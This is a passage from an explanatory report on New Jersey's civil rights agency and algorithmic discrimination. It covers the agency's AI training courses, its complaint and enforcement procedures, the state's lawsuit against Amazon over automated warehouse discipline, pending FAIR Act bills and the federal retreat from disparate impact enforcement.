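Small classes let people ask about their own situations, but they reach few people. Twenty full sessions of 50 participants each would teach 1,000 people, and New Jersey has 9.5 million residents, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Year in Review 2025* (2025). A recording would reach more people at little extra cost. The training unit does not record its courses, but DCR has posted a recording of its April 2024 webinar on home appraisals.

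The department's "No Hate in the Garden State" civil rights campaign, launched in September 2024, used television, radio, print and social media, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Year in Review 2024* (2024). No comparable campaign on algorithmic discrimination has come to light.

### Later sessions

A course on the subject was still available in spring 2026, this time for people who work in property. The North Central Jersey Association of Realtors' *FREE Webinar* lists a free 90-minute session scheduled for 7 April. The association advertised a second session for 30 April. The course covered tenant screening, property valuation models, criminal background checks and the danger of relying too heavily on automated systems in housing decisions.

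DCR probably taught the course, although neither listing names it as the teacher. Parts of the description match DCR's 2025 course almost word for word, and the same calendar included NCJAR's *NJ Division on Civil Rights Fair Chance in Housing Act Training*. NCJAR's *Data & Statistics* (2026) records that Scott Hirschfeld of DCR spoke at the association's online fair housing summit that month, on 13 April, and that the association then shared DCR's slides and a link to DCR's training courses.

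If the course was DCR's, the agency had adapted its general training for real estate agents. That seems worthwhile, because an agent can do more with advice about tenant screening than with a survey of AI in hiring and medicine. The course on criminal records counted towards the continuing education that New Jersey requires of agents, but no such credit appears in the AI listings, which may have made the AI course less attractive to them. There are no published attendance figures for any of the AI sessions.

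### Whether the lab and the training still operate

The latest AI training date in the public record is 30 April 2026. DCR has continued to develop training in other areas. WRNJ Radio reported that in July 2026 DCR announced a partnership with the National Center for Youth Law on programmes to help the state investigate civil rights violations in schools. The AI course may still be available on request, but no public source confirms this for late 2026.

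The lab is harder to trace. In spring 2025, DCR's home page listed "Innovation" as one of four priorities, alongside housing discrimination, hate and bias, and gender equity and reproductive rights. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Civil Rights Innovation Lab* (2025) shows that the lab's name was also a subject tag on the March 2025 release about Iyer's departure from DCR. Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025) reports that the department was still using the initiative's name in December 2025, when it called the disparate impact rules the initiative's "latest action". But those rules came from DCR's policy work and are not evidence of activity at the lab.

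The latest dated record that names the lab is the advertisement for a summer 2025 intern. No known public record shows a finished complaint blueprint, a tool that DCR credits to the lab, or a decision to close the lab. DCR could be running a small internal project without announcing it, so the lab's status in December 2026 is unknown.

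## How algorithmic discrimination is investigated and enforced

DCR handles a complaint about software the same way it handles one about a manager. The procedure comes from the LAD and is much older than the initiative. It suits people who know roughly what happened to them, but someone rejected by software may not know software was involved.

### From complaint to decision

Anyone who believes that a covered entity has discriminated against them may file a complaint with the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (DCR), with or without a lawyer. The statute, reprinted in DCR's *Law Against Discrimination* (2024), also lets the Attorney General, DCR's director and the state's labour and education commissioners file complaints. In investigations that the director starts, a separate Affirmative Enforcement Unit looks for patterns of discrimination.

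An individual complaint begins with an intake form, online or by phone. An investigator then interviews the person and, if the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (DCR) has jurisdiction, prepares a formal complaint for them to sign, according to DCR's *Division Investigations*. The accused party, called the respondent, must answer the complaint and provide its supporting evidence. The complainant may read the answer. In a case about hiring software, this could be when a rejected applicant first learns how the employer made its decision.

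The investigator may interview witnesses, visit the site and examine documents. The two sides can settle at any time. If they don't, DCR decides whether there is probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable suspicion that the respondent broke the law. This standard is easier to meet than the one at a hearing, so a complaint can pass this stage without complete statistics.

After DCR finds probable cause, the two sides have another chance to negotiate. If they don't reach an agreement, a state lawyer prosecutes the case in Superior Court or before the Office of Administrative Law, which hears disputes involving state agencies. In an administrative case, DCR's director makes the final decision, and the losing side can appeal to a court.

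If the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (DCR) finds no probable cause, the complainant can appeal but can't bring the same allegations to Superior Court as a new case. DCR's *File a Complaint* explains that a complainant may withdraw before that finding and sue instead. Someone who suspects a tool of discrimination but has little evidence may want to consider this.

People can also go straight to Superior Court, where either side may ask for a jury. They can't pursue the same claim there and at the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (DCR) at the same time. The disparate impact rules apply in both places. DCR's original proposal defined a complainant as someone who files a "verified complaint", the type DCR uses. DCR changed the definition after an employment lawyer pointed out that it could exclude people in court or arbitration.

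| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| File a complaint with DCR | 180 days after the alleged discrimination |
| Sue in Superior Court | 2 years |
| Ask to take an unresolved DCR complaint to the Office of Administrative Law | Any time after 180 days from filing |
| Move a housing case to Superior Court after a finding of probable cause | 20 days after receiving the finding |
| Appeal a finding of no probable cause | 45 days after DCR serves the finding |

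The 180-day deadline for filing with DCR can pass before a person learns that a tool was used. If an employer's software rejects an applicant on 1 March, her deadline is 28 August. If she first reads about the software in October, she can no longer file with DCR unless an exception applies, but she still has well over a year to sue.

### Remedies and penalties

If DCR's director finds discrimination, the director can order the respondent to stop, to hire or reinstate someone with back pay, or to give a tenant access to housing. The complainant can also receive damages for lost income and emotional distress. DCR may also require new policies or training. In a case about software, this could presumably include testing the tool or changing how staff use it.

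A complainant who wins may recover legal fees, but a respondent who wins can recover them only if the complainant acted in bad faith. Someone who files a complaint in good faith but is wrong about an opaque tool therefore doesn't risk paying the company's legal fees.

The LAD also provides for penalties, which go to the state treasury. The maximum is $10,000 for a first violation, $25,000 if the respondent has one earlier violation within five years, and $50,000 if it has two or more within seven years. For a large company, $10,000 is very little, so how a court counts violations matters a lot. The penalty provision has no rule for counting them when one program affects thousands of people. If a court found 1,000 separate first violations and imposed the maximum for each, the total would be $10 million.

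The Attorney General or the director can also ask a court to stop someone who "is about to engage in" an unlawful practice. They could in principle use this power against a tool before an employer starts using it.

### The Amazon warehouse case

On 22 October 2025, Platkin and Melville sued Amazon in Superior Court under the LAD. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) alleges that the company fails to accommodate pregnant workers and workers with disabilities in its New Jersey warehouses. Much of the case is about ordinary personnel practices, such as putting workers on unpaid leave while they wait for an answer to their accommodation requests. But two of the ten counts focus on productivity standards that Amazon enforces partly through automated discipline.

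According to the state, Amazon tracks how fast warehouse employees work and how many minutes they spend "off task". Its computers are programmed to trigger write-ups for the lowest performers at a site, and nobody checks first whether a disability, a pregnancy or an approved accommodation explains the slower work. Company policy also forbids lowering a worker's expected rate because of an accommodation.

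One employee could not count packages in bins above his head or below his waist. Amazon approved an accommodation, then wrote him up for counting too slowly. Its internal investigation later confirmed that the write-ups resulted from his disability, and Amazon recommended removing them. The case closely resembles the flagged breaks example in DCR's guidance.

Both counts allege disparate impact, one on workers with disabilities and the other on pregnant workers. The state argues that the productivity system is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms these groups, that it isn't necessary, and that less discriminatory alternatives exist. Two weeks later, DCR adopted rules containing much the same test.

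The evidence for these counts is still incomplete. DCR reviewed a random sample from more than 27,000 accommodation requests that workers made over two years. But the state's account of the productivity system describes individual workers and doesn't compare how often Amazon disciplines them with how often it disciplines other employees. The state will probably need that comparison to win on disparate impact. A complaint doesn't have to contain all the evidence, and the state can seek more of Amazon's records during the case.

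Amazon says it approves more than 99% of requests for pregnancy-related accommodations, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey Claims Amazon Discriminated Against Pregnant, Disabled Workers* (2025). That figure, if correct, counts strongly against the claim that the company routinely denies such requests. It doesn't rebut the claim about automated discipline, because a worker with an approved accommodation could still receive a write-up.

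A judge has refused to dismiss the case, The Jersey Vindicator reported in an article on a later lawsuit against Amazon. The state can continue, but it still has to prove its allegations. New Jersey filed the later lawsuit in August 2026. According to NAAG's *Case Details*, it is an antitrust case about Amazon's power over the companies that deliver its packages, and it doesn't involve the LAD.

The Amazon suit is evidence that the state will use the LAD to challenge an automated system. It is weaker evidence that the initiative increased enforcement, because the docket number of DCR's earlier administrative case suggests that the case dates from 2023, before the initiative began.

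### Other cases and home appraisals

A search of news about AI discrimination settlements and tenant screening findings turned up no other LAD case against an automated tool. There may be others, because the search didn't cover hiring software, online advertisements, home appraisals or harassment through new technology.

Some cases may involve software without the public knowing. In spring 2025, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights announced a finding of probable cause against a housing provider over a minimum-income requirement. The announcement's headline doesn't mention software, but a landlord can easily build such a requirement into a screening program, and the legal problem would be much the same.

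The state's known work on home appraisals is guidance. In 2024, DCR and the Division of Consumer Affairs started an initiative to explain how the LAD applies to appraisal discrimination, including the use of automated valuation models, which estimate a home's value from data such as recent sales. If discrimination has held down prices in a mostly Black neighbourhood, a model that relies on those prices may undervalue homes there, which may reduce how much owners can borrow. The New Jersey Attorney General's Office mentioned the initiative when it launched the wider technology programme, but cited no investigation or penalty resulting from it.

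### Finding out that a tool was used

A rejected job applicant may receive only a short email that doesn't mention software, whereas a homeowner who receives a low valuation can at least get a second one. The applicant needs specific facts to file a complaint, and proving disparate impact also requires other applicants' results, which the employer or its vendor holds.

The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey asked DCR to explore requiring disclosure of automated tools. DCR replied that the disparate impact rules were not the place for notice requirements. This has some logic, since DCR maintained that the rules only restated existing law, and a general duty to notify applicants would have been hard to present as existing law. But notice remains only a suggestion in the guidance, so the people best placed to complain about a tool may never learn of it.

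Disclosure alone wouldn't give applicants proof of discrimination, because an applicant who learns that an employer uses software still doesn't know how it scored anyone else. A DCR investigation can help, as in the Amazon case, where the agency examined far more requests than any one worker could have seen. But DCR first needs a reason to investigate. Discriminatory advertisements are public, so DCR could look for them with the scanning tool it considered in 2024. A hiring program's rejections are harder to find because usually only the company can see them all, and each rejected applicant sees only their own.

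### The bills before the legislature

In November 2026, state lawmakers were considering four bills on automated decisions. One of them, A4981, would require employers to notify workers and unions in writing before using certain monitoring and decision-making systems. Employers would also first have to obtain an independent assessment of each system, according to Brodner (2026) in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*.

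The bill and its Senate version, S4075, are known as the FAIR Act. The Assembly bill would also require meaningful human oversight of employment decisions that involve these systems, and let workers challenge decisions made against them. An employer couldn't discipline someone for missing a quota it had never disclosed, or solely because of data from continuous time-tracking tools such as keystroke loggers. The bill would give similar protections to people affected by automated decisions about public benefits.

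In a case like Amazon's, the state has to show that automatic write-ups disproportionately harm pregnant workers or workers with disabilities. Under A4981, a worker could instead object that nobody had properly reviewed the decision, without statistics about other employees.

The New Jersey State AFL-CIO, a labour federation, launched a campaign for the bill on 24 September. *Not Fired by a Robot* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the federation's president, Charles Wowkanech, accepted that AI can make work safer and more productive but argued that developers collect the rewards while workers bear the risk. The campaign's website, FAIR Act NJ (2026), argues that because it is illegal for people to discriminate at work, "the same should go for AI". But the LAD already applies when an employer discriminates through software, so the bill's main contribution would be to make such discrimination easier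 to discover and challenge.

Business representatives gave competing testimony at a committee hearing on 16 November. The cost of the assessments is a concern, especially for a small company that buys an ordinary scheduling or hiring product. An employer would have to pay for an assessment even if its system had never harmed anyone. The best answer is that workers can rarely detect the harm themselves, so a check that depends on a complaint may come too late or never happen. Basing the requirement on the size of the employer or the importance of the decision might meet part of the objection.

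The Assembly Science, Innovation and Technology Committee discussed A4981 at that hearing but didn't vote on it. As of late September, S4075 was still in the Senate Labor Committee. The Assembly committee advanced the other three bills, on tenant screening, mortgage lending and insurance claims. None of the four bills was law as of the latest report, on 20 November.

The tenant-screening bill covers a subject that the disparate impact rules barely address. Legal Services of New Jersey had asked DCR to include tenant-screening reports and eviction records in the rules' definition of credit history. DCR declined, saying that the reports were relevant to that definition only for the credit information in them, but added that tenants could still challenge the use of the reports. The insurance bill covers another area that the rules leave unclear, but it concerns claims and might not help with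 pricing.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024, the Justice Department and other federal agencies said that their existing powers applied to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". A year later, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department went further by issuing an opinion against the federal hiring guidelines.

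The order's central argument was that disparate impact liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. New Jersey's rules don't require this, since they let an employer justify unequal results. But a cautious employer might still adjust its results to reduce its legal risk, especially without a numerical threshold to rely on.

New Jersey issued its own disparate impact rules under Platkin in December 2025. DCR had proposed them before the election, so they did not begin as a response to Trump. But by the time they took effect, they also preserved in state law a form of protection that federal agencies were abandoning.

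The order can't change the LAD. New Jersey's Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the state law in *Gerety* (2005). A search that didn't include court dockets found no federal lawsuit against the New Jersey rules.

Fourteen attorneys general from other states jointly defended disparate impact on 17 September 2026, when they issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026). They argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that examining a policy's effects can expose disguised intentional discrimination. New York, California and Massachusetts signed the guidance, but New Jersey is not listed among the signatories. Its absence doesn't show that Davenport opposes the guidance, and New Jersey's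 own rules remain in force.

Federal policy affects DCR most directly in housing. To stay certified by the federal housing department (HUD) and share work with it, DCR must protect people at least as well as HUD's standards require. DCR may also exceed those standards, so if HUD lowered them, this requirement wouldn't force DCR to weaken its own rules.
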